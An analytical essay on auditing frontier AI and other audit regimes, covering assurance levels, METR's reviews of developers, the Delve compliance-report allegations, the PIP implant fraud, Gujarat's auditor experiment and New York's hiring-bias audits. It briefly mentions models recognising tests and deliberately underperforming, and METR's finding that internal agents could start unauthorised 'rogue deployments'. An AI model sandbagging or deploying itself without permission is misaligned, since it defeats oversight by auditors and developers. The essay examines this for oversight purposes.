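An audit of one product can be accurate and still give a misleading picture of the developer. The developer of a well-behaved public chatbot may also have a riskier internal model, or may loosen a filter the week after the audit. A model that refuses harmful requests in conversation may still do harm when it uses many tools in sequence. A company with a secure public service may also leave its model's weights, the numbers that define the model, easy to steal.

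Under the proposal, auditors would therefore examine models and the systems around them, computing hardware, and how the company makes decisions. They would check hardware because unaccounted-for computing power may point to a model the company hasn't disclosed. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and harms from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence.

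### What each kind of access can support

Suppose the developer that supplies Larkfield's language model says the model can't help anyone plan a cyberattack and that a safety team approved its release.

An auditor with outside access sends the model requests and reads the replies. One working piece of attack software would disprove the first claim, but even a thousand refusals wouldn't prove it, because a more skilful attacker might succeed or the refusals might come from a separate filter. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes letting auditors switch the filters off, even at its lowest level of assurance, so that they could say what would happen if the filters failed.

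Access to a model's internals lets an auditor make stronger claims about what the model can't do. An auditor who has the weights can train the model further on attack software and see whether a hidden ability appears. They can also study the model's internal activity for signs that it is deliberately underperforming, which matters because models can often recognise a test. These methods are still imperfect, so an auditor can claim little more than that they searched hard and found nothing.

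Auditors can use training records to check whether the test questions were in the training data, which would make good scores unreliable. They can also check whether the developer trained other models that it didn't disclose.

None of this shows whether the safety team approved the release or a manager overruled the team. To find out, the auditor needs access to decision records and staff. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, argues in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors need people most of all, and that a million documents are as useless to them as none. That seems overstated, since auditors also need records to check what people tell them, but they do need someone to explain which documents matter.

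The auditor needs logs to assess how a model behaves in use. Questioning the public version of Claude, however extensively, would not have revealed the false murder tip.

Because companies have good reasons to worry about leaks, the proposal suggests monitored laptops, work on company premises, and computing environments where auditors can run tests without copying the model. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested software for the last of these, but only on small systems that weren't in production. Under the proposal, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion if a company refuses access without a good reason. That is stricter than ISO/IEC 42001, under which the certifier only has to decline the audit.

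### Four levels of assurance

The proposal ties what an auditor may conclude to how much the auditor saw. The example conclusions and the rough costs are the paper's own:

| Level | Time and access | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to one system, some internal documents | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems | $300,000–$600,000 |
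| 2, moderate | Months; some internals, sample logs, staff interviews | The auditor reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release rule | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Years; all models, any decision or process | No undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
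| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, surprise inspections, several audit teams | The company kept to agreed limits on training, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

The paper recommends level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. According to the paper, the top two levels were not yet feasible in January 2026.

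Stating the level on the report would improve on a mark, which looks the same however long the audit took. But the example conclusions concern what a model could do in tests or what a company did, and none predicts how the model will treat a householder. Auditors at level 3 would come closest, by continuously monitoring how deployed models behave, but they would still be reporting on past conversations.

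### Findings that expire

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes making a certificate's validity depend on conditions, rather than fixing it at three years as ISO/IEC 42001 certificates do. Each certificate would name the model version, its safety settings and how customers access it. If any of these changed materially, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until someone had reviewed the change. Auditors would examine areas that change slowly, such as governance, once or twice a year. New releases and serious incidents would trigger separate reviews, and automated monitoring would track whatever changes daily.

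The hard part of setting the threshold is deciding which changes count, and the paper acknowledges that there is no consensus. If all of Larkfield's 473 changes a year counted, buyers would learn to ignore the warning. Monitoring behaviour could help, since it might catch the effect of a change that seemed trivial from its description.

### Who pays, and who gets too close

Under the proposal, lead auditors could not hold shares in the company, audit firms would keep consulting strictly separate from auditing, and people moving between an audit firm and the company would wait before starting the new role. Auditors would choose their own methods. The company would agree not to look at or train on their test questions without consent.

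The weak point of these proposals is that developers pay their own auditors. In other fields, rules treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it supplies 10 or 15 per cent of the firm's fees. An auditor whose only clients were six frontier developers, all charged the same, would get about 17 per cent of its fees from each. The paper suggests that AI may need a higher threshold, which would be easier for auditors to meet but wouldn't make them more independent. The paper favours ending auditors' financial dependence on the companies they audit and calls for progress on this by the end of 2026, but it doesn't settle on an alternative.

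Auditors can also get too close to the companies they audit. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams and the right to publish. Lilian Edwards, a professor emerita of law, told Krywko that this was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". She is probably right about the danger, but an auditor who never works alongside the staff may not learn whom to ask. Rotating the evaluators might reduce the risk of capture.

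### Trying out an audit of process and results

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, proposes a scoring grid for individual systems. An assessor interviews everyone from executives to the people the system affects, collects data, code and documents, and grades each stage of the work from "lagging" to "industry-leading". Each item gets one grade for the team's process and another for its results. The overall grades include "inadequate access", so a company can't pass by withholding evidence. The proposal leaves open what a good score would be.

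The two trials involved interviews with 11 people. The document-tagging tool existed largely because managers wanted to be seen doing something with AI. Its designer described "building something that no one was asking for", and the company never deployed it. In the housing project, a staff member who used the tool wanted to know how its recommendations affected people afterwards but had no way to find out. Testing the model's accuracy would not have revealed either problem.

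However, the researchers didn't collect the data, performance results or documents in either trial, so they tested only the half of the method that concerns process. They didn't interview anyone who needed housing. They also don't claim that better process grades lead to better systems, which would take years of comparison to establish. Six outside experts, mostly from finance and the car industry, thought the method sound after a ten-minute presentation. One found it less suited to general-purpose AI, and another couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to outside assurance. The accounting firm PwC, which has an interest in a market for assurance, sponsored the university centre that helped fund the work.

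### Certifying deployed systems against each other

Papakonstantinou and colleagues want certifiers to judge real-world results. They distinguish a system's outputs, such as its error rate in tests, from its outcomes, meaning what happens to people who use it. They propose tiered certificates so that buyers can compare deployed systems. The higher tiers would require evidence that the system does some good. Their model is LEED, the American green-building scheme, which has four levels and doesn't require perfection on every criterion.

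They scored ten existing schemes and frameworks from published documents and found that none requires evidence of benefit. Some of the scores are debatable. ISO/IEC 42001 gets "none" for market signalling, though Anthropic and Salesforce use it for that purpose. The scorers may have meant that the standard doesn't let buyers rank the two companies.

In response to the objection that companies can't measure all this, the paper points out that frontier developers already have test results, monitoring logs and incident records, which certifiers would only need to standardise and verify. I think that works for the lowest tier, but it doesn't work for the higher ones, because most of this evidence concerns outputs and, according to the paper, there is no accepted way to measure benefit. Suppose 4 per cent of householders who ask Larkfield's assistant about disconnection lose their electricity,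 against 6 per cent of those who telephone. The assistant may be helping, or people in the worst trouble may prefer to phone. Larkfield's logs don't contain the proper comparison a certifier would need to tell.

The second objection is that this is a job for the law. The reply is that law sets a minimum but arrives late, so certification can operate in the meantime. The two can coexist, but certification can also be slow because it needs agreed measures. Certification had to wait for the legislature in the paper's own example, a Connecticut law of June 2026 that sets up a pilot in which independent organisations check AI systems against objectives that the state defines.

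The paper acknowledges that buyers may not care, and proposes that procurement rules require the certificate, as happened with SOC 2 when large customers began to demand it from suppliers. This could plausibly lead to adoption, but those customers were protecting their own data. An energy supplier choosing an assistant may care less about outcomes that affect householders.

### What outsiders have examined so far

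The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a chapter on the most capable models. A developer that signs it agrees to test such a model for the most serious risks and to have qualified independent evaluators test it too. The independent tests are not required if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if the developer searched early for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. After release, the developer must also give outside evaluators free access to the most capable version, its written reasoning, and a version with the fewest safeguards, again with an exception for similarly safe models. This is much more access than ordinary customers get, but the evaluators mainly test the model, so they may learn little about whether the company follows its own rules.

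Several outside reviews of frontier developers were finished in 2026, most by METR, and none produced a certificate. *Frontier AI Auditing* counts an earlier review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), among the first audits at level 1. In that kind of review, the company writes an argument that its models are safe enough, and METR checks the argument.

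An audit's reasoning matters as much as its verdict, as the review METR (2026) published in May shows. METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests, because it found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. The staff survey was too small and badly framed, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". A pass-or-fail mark would have recorded METR's agreement but not its reasons or its criticism of the evidence. METR expected Anthropic to revise its public report, which would be at least a modest effect on conduct.

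Reviewers' access has varied widely. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models and private information about how they used and monitored them. METR concluded that internal agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", which run without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't make them hard to shut down. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but they could have dropped out silently before approving the release of any private information. METR says it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based on Anthropic's report alone. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but made no redactions.

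Auditors got deeper access in a November assessment, but readers could not see much of the evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic supplied extensive private data, then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help rival developers. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions mattered. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic evidently didn't suppress that awkward finding, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust, as they do with a certificate.

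Audits may soon be routine. A new Illinois law requires frontier developers to have independent audits every year and sets rules on access and publication, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, a summary by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition. California will bar unregistered firms from auditing AI. At the federal level, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary commitment in September (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). They have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

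## The Delve allegations and the reliability of auditors

The AI companies that have agreed to hire auditors by the end of 2026 will depend on those auditors to check what they sign. In March 2026 an anonymous writer alleged that auditors had signed hundreds of security reports without checking them. The reports covered customers of Delve, an American start-up that sells software to help companies pass compliance audits. Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar dropped out of MIT in 2023 to build Delve, which quickly reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026).

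A careless auditor also lowers the value of other auditors' work. Suppose 100 companies apply for a mark and 60 deserve it. A careful auditor passes 57 of the 60 and 4 of the other 40, so a buyer who sees the mark can be about 93 per cent sure that the company deserves it. If an auditor passes everyone, the buyer can be only 60 per cent sure, the same as without the mark. If 100 similar companies go to each auditor and buyers can't tell the certificates apart, 117 of the 161 certified companies, or 73 per cent, deserve the mark. The careful auditor's clients have paid for a stricter audit, but buyers trust them no more than the careless auditor's clients.

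### What the leaked files contain

The accuser, who uses the name DeepDelver, worked for one of Delve's clients. In December 2025, several hundred clients received an email saying that Delve had left a spreadsheet of links to their draft audit reports open to the public. DeepDelver and people at other client companies then analysed the files.

Most of them are SOC 2 reports on how companies protect data. The company describes its own systems, but an accountant has to design the tests and write the conclusions. A Type II report covers how the security measures worked over a period, not just on one day. These are the main counts that DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, published:

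| What DeepDelver counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Files in the leak | 575: 494 SOC 2 reports and 81 forms for ISO 27001, the information-security standard |
| SOC 2 reports with the same sentence about security software | 493 of 494 |
| Type II reports with the same tests and conclusions | 259 of 259 |
| Clients' public security pages with the same 51 measures | 321 of 322 |

The second row shows that 493 reports shared a sentence, not that the whole reports were identical. The sentence is in the part where a company describes itself, and standard wording there could be lazy but innocent. The third row is much more serious because it concerns the part the accountant is supposed to write. All 259 Type II reports stated, for example, that nobody could test how the company deletes a departing customer's data, because no customer had left. If each company had a 95 per cent chance of keeping every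 customer for three months, the chance that all 259 did so would be 0.95²⁵⁹, or about two in a million. All 259 reports also omitted the same word from another conclusion.

DeepDelver also alleges that Delve wrote the conclusions before anyone had seen the evidence. Some clients had not yet supplied a description of their company, a network diagram or a signature, but their drafts already contained the auditor's verdict and test results. One draft had random letters where the client's name should have been. Another had one audit firm's cover and a different firm's licence number.

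This is strong evidence that Delve produced drafts from a template with the conclusions already filled in. It is weaker evidence about what the auditors did next, because an auditor could take such a draft, run the tests and correct it. DeepDelver compared some drafts with the final reports, including those for the companies Ziina and Cluely, and reports that the text had not changed. A few comparisons can't show what happened to all 494. Still, an auditor who had really tested 259 companies would probably have found at least one that had lost a customer.

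DeepDelver's account of their own company is more direct, but it rests on the word of an anonymous writer. According to the account, the company accepted ready-made minutes of a board meeting that never happened, and the auditor's report recorded daily backups that the company did not make. The process took about four hours, plus two for each employee, but doing the work properly afterwards took more than 200 hours.

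According to DeepDelver, over 99 per cent of Delve's clients in the previous six months had used one of two audit firms, Accorp and Gradient. The important allegation is that these firms approved whatever Delve gave them without testing it. DeepDelver also emphasises that they are based in India, but an Indian auditor can test a backup as well as an American one.

DeepDelver thought that another auditor, Prescient, had written its own tests and conclusions for its report on the software company Lovable, but found Delve's standard company description and the same ready-made minutes in the file. If that is right, even a more careful auditor relied on evidence that Delve had supplied to everyone.

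### Delve's denial and the response since

In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, Delve denies the allegations. The company says it gives customers a draft to edit, and that licensed auditors then independently test the controls and issue the final report. It attributes the similar wording to common standards and auditors' templates, and describes the ready-made minutes as starting points that customers must revise. It also says customers may choose their own auditor.

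That could explain the shared descriptions, but not why a draft would contain test results before the tests were done, unless the auditors routinely replaced those results. Delve could have shown that they did by publishing some drafts alongside the final reports.

The company's later statement was more apologetic. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik wrote that Delve had grown quickly and fallen short of its own standard. He announced that Delve was removing audit firms that didn't meet its standards, offering customers free repeat audits, and halting any automation that "interacts with audit workflows". He didn't admit fraud, but he implied that some of the auditors weren't good enough, after the company had first described them as established, independent firms.

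Kaushik also argued that the accuser was an attacker who had bought Delve's service under false pretences and stolen its data, and that the posts mixed fabricated claims with screenshots taken out of context. The theft, if it happened, wouldn't make the files false. Kaushik called the spreadsheet Delve's own audit-tracking document, so at least its existence is not in dispute.

The Tech reported that the start-up accelerator Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory, which Kocalar described as "parting ways". Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that Lovable and two other clients announced that they were moving to rival platforms. These business decisions don't establish that the allegations are true. No court, regulator or accreditation body appears to have ruled publicly on the allegations.

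One customer, Scape, maintained in *Our response to the Delve compliance report* that its security measures existed whether or not Delve had verified them properly. That may well be true, since a bad audit doesn't make a company insecure. But Scape's customers wanted the report so that they wouldn't have to take Scape's word for it. Scape also said that its auditor, Accorp, was peer-reviewed under a programme of the accountants' body AICPA, and announced a new independent review.

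In peer review, one accounting firm inspects another's work every three years, according to AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025). A reviewer who reads only one report may notice nothing wrong, because a copied report can look fine on its own. The AICPA changed its advice in May 2026, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026). If a firm's timetable looks unreasonable or there are other signs of risk, reviewers may now compare several of its SOC 2 reports, often about five. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical, the work doesn't meet professional standards. The article doesn't name Delve, and the new advice is not a finding against it.

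Comparing five reports would almost certainly expose a firm that copies all of them. But if a firm copies one report in five, a random sample of five will include at least two copies only about 26 per cent of the time. The comparison also detects only copied text, so a firm that used a language model to reword each report could pass without having tested anything.

### Which certificates are in doubt

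The leaked files concern SOC 2 and ISO 27001. DeepDelver also disputes Delve's work on American health-privacy law and European data-protection law. None of the files DeepDelver counted relates to ISO/IEC 42001, and DeepDelver identifies no false certificate for that standard. DeepDelver writes that Delve's software didn't support the standard and that Delve sent clients who wanted it to outside consultants, who did the work by hand.

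Delve did sell help with ISO 42001 certification, however. Delve's *ISO 42001*, a sales page, promises compliance "in days, not months", although its timetable allows one to two weeks for setting up the software and one to three for the audit. Schellman describes a gap of four to twelve weeks just between the two stages of the audit. A fast audit of a small, well-prepared company isn't necessarily bad, but on Delve's timetable the auditor would have at most three weeks for work that usually takes much longer.

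In December 2025, Delve's security page about itself also carried the labels "ISO 42001 Compliant" and "Continuously monitored". The page offered a compliance report but did not name a certifier. "Compliant" could mean that an accredited certifier had issued Delve a certificate, or only that Delve believed it met the standard.

### PIP: real audits of the wrong thing

Honest certifiers warn that they may miss fraud. Schellman, for example, states on an ISO 27001 certificate issued in 2026 to the company behind the forum software Discourse that its audits "are not designed to detect or prevent criminal activity". The best-known case of fraud that a certifier missed involved the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), which filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world received PIP implants.

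Nobody disputes that PIP's audits took place. In 1997 PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, as its notified body for the CE marking. TÜV Rheinland examined the quality system and the design file, and its auditors visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008. They announced every visit, so PIP could hide the industrial gel and the paperwork for it. The auditors never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants examined. French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010.

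Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had her PIP implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that the delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP wasn't using the approved gel. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU Court of Justice what a notified body had to do under the medical-devices directive then in force.

In February 2017, the EU court held in *Schmitt* (C-219/15) that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or inspect business records. But if a notified body had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its duties. The court also held that the directive was meant to protect patients, but left the question of whether they could claim damages from a notified body that had failed in its duties to national law.

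The German court dismissed Schmitt's claim four months later because nobody had established that TÜV Rheinland had seen any such warning sign. In France, however, a court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared it in 2015, but France's highest civil court quashed that decision in 2018. In 2021, appeal courts in Aix-en-Provence and Paris held that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. TÜV Rheinland has maintained that it did its job properly and that PIP deceived it.

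The courts worked from the same interpretation of EU law, but the result depended on what the auditors should have noticed. This gives certifiers an incentive to check fewer records, because under *Schmitt* warning signs create the duty to look harder, and an auditor who checks fewer records comes across fewer of them.

EU law has since become stricter for medical devices. The 2017 regulation that replaced the directive requires notified bodies to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and to test a sample of devices. The EU AI Act's annex on notified bodies requires periodic audits but doesn't require any of them to be unannounced.

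A company could easily commit PIP's kind of fraud with AI. Suppose Larkfield shows its certifier an assistant that runs on an expensive language model, then gives householders one that runs on a cheap model. The test records would be genuine, and the management system might look excellent. But if the expensive model costs 2p a conversation, 40,000 conversations a day should cost about £292,000 a year. An auditor who asked for the year's invoices from the supplier and found they totalled only £30,000 would know something was wrong, without needing to understand language models.

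### When the client chooses the auditor

TÜV Rheinland worked for PIP, and Delve's customers paid for their own audits. The patients and buyers who relied on the results had no say in who did the checking.

Suppose an auditor charges £10,000 for an audit that costs £7,000 to do carefully and £1,000 to sign without testing. Skipping the tests adds £6,000 to the profit. If the auditor would lose £300,000 of future business when exposed, skipping them is profitable as long as the chance of exposure is below 2 per cent. A strict auditor may also lose the client, who can go elsewhere next year.

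Most auditors don't reason like this, and many would be ashamed to. But a client who wants an easy audit needs to find only one who does. DeepDelver's employer is an example of such a client. By DeepDelver's own account, the company adopted policies it knew were inaccurate because it lacked the time to rewrite them. It had also bargained Delve down from $15,000 to $6,000, with an ISO 27001 certificate and a security test included. DeepDelver later asked Gradient for a quote and reports being offered both audits for less than $2,000 in total, which would leave very little for testing. The messages are not public.

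Compliance software companies may create another conflict of interest by finding the auditor for their clients. In the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, published in February 2026, accountants described software companies that had built networks of audit firms, often small ones, and sent them clients. An audit firm that gets most of its work this way has to please the software company as well as the client, and the software company has promised the client speed. Several of the accountants worked for firms that compete with these cheap auditors, so they had a commercial reason to complain. But one of them, Terry O'Brien of Schellman, described reports that were identical except for the client's logo, weeks before DeepDelver published the counts.

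IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) recommends that buyers ask whether the auditor designed its own tests, whether it has a business relationship with the software company, and how many clients it audits a year. The last question is particularly useful because a firm with five auditors and 600 clients can't spend much time on each one.

### The Gujarat experiment

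The best evidence on whether better incentives produce better audits comes from pollution control. The Indian state of Gujarat required certain factories to have an outside auditor measure their pollution every year. Each factory chose and paid its auditor. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test an alternative, and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

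They took 473 factories and randomly chose about half for the new arrangement, which ran for two years. The other factories carried on as before. At the chosen factories, the researchers made several changes together:

1. They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a fixed rate that covered the cost of proper measurements.
3. They sent independent engineers to repeat some of the measurements soon afterwards. The auditors knew that these back-checks would happen, but not where.
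4. In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings had been accurate.

The old system was very unreliable. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, while the back-checks showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, which suggests that they had decided in advance what to report.

Under the new arrangement, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Auditors who worked in both groups of factories during the same period reported more truthfully at those under the new arrangement, so differences in honesty or skill between auditors can't explain the result.

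Factories with the new audits also reduced their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations or so, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters. This matters more than the improvement in reporting, because accurate reports alone don't reduce the pollution that people nearby are exposed to.

Because the researchers introduced the changes together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. The back-checks probably mattered a lot. In the earlier example, an auditor gained £6,000 by leaving out the tests. If a second team repeats one audit in five and always detects a false report, the auditor's expected loss from exposure is a fifth of £300,000, or £60,000. Leaving out the tests would then lose the auditor money on average, even if the client still chose the auditor.

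### What AI schemes have adopted

AI schemes have adopted very little of this:

| What changed in Gujarat | Nearest equivalent for AI |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | For some systems under the EU AI Act, the Commission appoints the notified body. It does not have to choose at random. |
| Payment from a central fund | None in the main schemes. Even when the Commission appoints the notified body, the provider pays it directly. |
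| Back-checks | Accreditation bodies watch certifiers at work, and AIUC repeats its own technical tests every quarter. |
| Pay for accuracy | AIUC may lose money on insurance if an agent it has certified fails. |

The equivalents in the third row are weaker than they look. An auditor who knows that an accreditation body's assessor is present will probably do the job properly that day. When AIUC repeats its tests, it is checking a certificate that it issued itself. In Gujarat, a different team took the second measurement, and the auditor couldn't tell in advance which readings the team would repeat.

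Journal of Accountancy reports that the AICPA is considering a different remedy, a quality centre whose membership could serve as a badge for good audit firms. The badge could help buyers choose a firm, but somebody would still have to check the auditors' work, and the firms would presumably pay for membership.

Random assignment would be the hardest part to copy. Few firms can assess a frontier model, and some of them already advise its developer, whereas Gujarat had many auditors who could measure chimney emissions. A developer might also object to sharing confidential information with an auditor it didn't choose. These problems are smaller for ordinary ISO/IEC 42001 audits. An accreditation body could keep a list of competent certifiers and assign one at random to Larkfield, which would pay a standard fee into a common fund.

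Back-checks depend on measuring the same thing twice. An engineer can return to a chimney a few days later and test it by the same method against the same legal limit. Larkfield's assistant may have changed about nine times in a week. It can also answer the same question differently on two occasions, and it may recognise that it is being tested. ISO/IEC 42001 also provides no outside limit to compare the second result with.

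Back-checks can work quite well for some AI evidence. Suppose AIUC reports five failures in 1,000 tests on version 3.2, and a second team repeats a random 200 of them on a stored copy of that version. The team should expect about one failure. Three could easily be bad luck, since three or more would occur about 8 per cent of the time. Twelve would mean that the first result was wrong or somebody had changed the assistant. Larkfield would have to keep an exact copy of each certified version, including its prompt, tools and the pages it retrieved, which few schemes now require.

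A second auditor can also recheck records, such as the supplier's invoices or the date on which a manager signed off a release. Conduct is harder to check. An auditor who arrives in May can't observe a safety meeting held in March to see whether the managers listened to the tester who had doubts. The auditor can read the minutes and interview the same people, but they have already given their account once and know what the auditor wants to hear. Delve's ready-made minutes would have looked the same to both auditors, unless one of them had asked the directors separately where they had met.

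The fall in pollution may not carry over either. Gujarat's regulator could punish factories and, in serious cases, close them, so owners had a strong reason to clean up once the readings were accurate. A private certifier can only withdraw its mark. If Larkfield's buyers don't check whether the certificate is still valid, even an honest audit might not change how the assistant treats householders.

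## New York City's bias audits: whether required disclosure changes conduct

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to have outsiders audit their automated hiring tools for bias every year and to publish the results. The city can fine employers that don't. The law was the first of its kind, and researchers began collecting the published audits within a week, so there is some evidence on how companies responded.

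### What employers have to publish

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote the detailed rules and enforces the law. According to DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023), an employer may use an automated employment decision tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received certain notices. The law covers promotion as well as hiring.

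These duties apply to the employer that uses the tool, not the vendor that built it, because the city has little power over software companies based elsewhere. Employers post the audits on their own websites, and the city keeps no central list. The auditor must have no financial stake in the outcome, but the employer still hires the auditor, as factories did under Gujarat's old system.

The audit compares applicants by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. Voluntary ethics schemes such as IEEE CertifAIEd score evidence on bias against a pass mark, but Local Law 144 doesn't set one. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) point out in *Auditing Work* that an employer whose tool produces very unequal results only has to publish the figures, and doesn't have to repair the tool or stop using it. Other laws against discrimination still apply. The hope was that applicants would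 use the figures to decide where to apply, and that employers would press vendors for fairer tools.

### The impact ratio and what it leaves out

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. Suppose a hotel in Queens uses software to decide which applicants get an interview, and it selects 80 of 200 men and 60 of 200 women:

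Men: 80 ÷ 200 = 40 per cent

Women: 60 ÷ 200 = 30 per cent

Impact ratio for women: 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75

American employment practice has long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, under what is called the four-fifths rule. It is only a rule of thumb, so a ratio of 0.75 doesn't show whether the hotel broke the law, and neither would 0.85.

The ratio also doesn't measure accuracy. Software that picked applicants at random would score close to 1, even if many of the people it picked were unsuited to the job. The ratio doesn't explain the gap either. Fewer women may have listed experience of night shifts, or the software may mark down anyone with a career break, and the hotel would need to respond differently in each case. Nor does the ratio show how many people applied. If the software selected 8 of 20 men and 6 of 20 women, the ratio would again be 0.75, but selecting two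 more women would close the gap.

New York's required audit does not cover age, disability or pregnancy. That is a serious omission, because the first American settlement over bias in hiring software concerned age. In 2023 iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a case about a system that automatically rejected older applicants.

The published figure may not describe the employer's own applicants, because employers that use the same tool can pool their data. Suppose the hotel's 400 applicants are pooled with 1,800 men and 1,800 women who applied to other employers, where the tool selected 40 per cent of each group. The pooled rates are 800 of 2,000 men and 780 of 2,000 women, so the hotel can publish a ratio of about 0.98. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, analysed all 116 audits they could find up to early November 2024, and often couldn't tell how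 much of the data came from the employer itself. About one report in six used test data instead of real applicants, and in some of these the auditor had generated the scores with a random-number function.

If a tool gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median. Suppose 100 of the 200 men and 100 of the 200 women do, which gives a ratio of 1. If the hotel interviews only the top 40 applicants, and 28 of them are men, then 14 per cent of the men and 6 per cent of the women get interviews, a ratio of 0.43.

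Many applicants don't state their sex or race, and the auditor leaves them out of the calculation. Suppose the software also assessed 100 people of unknown sex. If they were all women and it rejected every one, the women's rate would fall to 60 ÷ 300, or 20 per cent, and the ratio to 0.5. If it selected them all, the ratio would be 1.33. Under extreme assumptions like these, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70 per cent of the published ratios could have been below 0.8. The share was 28 per cent when they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of sex and race as the others.

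### Searching for the audits

In September 2023, Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law* identified only five companies with public audit results. Researchers who searched harder had already found audits from 14 employers and five vendors by early August, which suggests that the audits were hard to find.

The first systematic search came that autumn. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), researchers recruited 155 Cornell University students to act as job seekers and took a random sample of 391 employers, mostly from those that had recently hired Cornell graduates. For each employer, a student spent up to 30 minutes searching its website and its pages on two job sites for an audit and for the notice to applicants. The researchers checked what the students found and asked employers about anything the search had missed.

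| Employers | Number checked | Audits found | Notices found |
|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| With no such jobs open | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both a notice and an audit. The students clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit, often without success. Someone applying for many jobs would probably have given up sooner.

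A missing audit doesn't prove a breach. The employer may not use such a tool, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover the one it uses. It may have emailed the notice to applicants, or put the audit somewhere the students didn't look. It may also have broken the law, either unknowingly or to hide a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can't tell which explanation is true. Finding 18 audits among the 391 employers would suggest high compliance if only 20 of them used tools that the law covers, but low compliance if 200 did.

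The sample leans towards professional jobs, so it may not represent supermarkets or warehouses. Because the students didn't submit applications, they also couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants. But the later, longer search by Gerchick and colleagues didn't find many more employers. They found audits for about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, although an industry report had found that over 98 per cent of those companies use applicant-tracking software. The law wouldn't cover some of that software.

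### How employers stay outside the law

The law covers a tool only if it replaces or "substantially assists" human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Groves and colleagues attribute this narrow definition to industry lobbying.

Suppose the hotel ranks applicants using the software's score for 40 per cent of the weight, experience for 35 per cent and languages for 25 per cent. It then needs an audit. If it changes the weights to 35 per cent for the score and 40 per cent for experience, it no longer needs one, although it uses the same software and may well end up with much the same shortlist.

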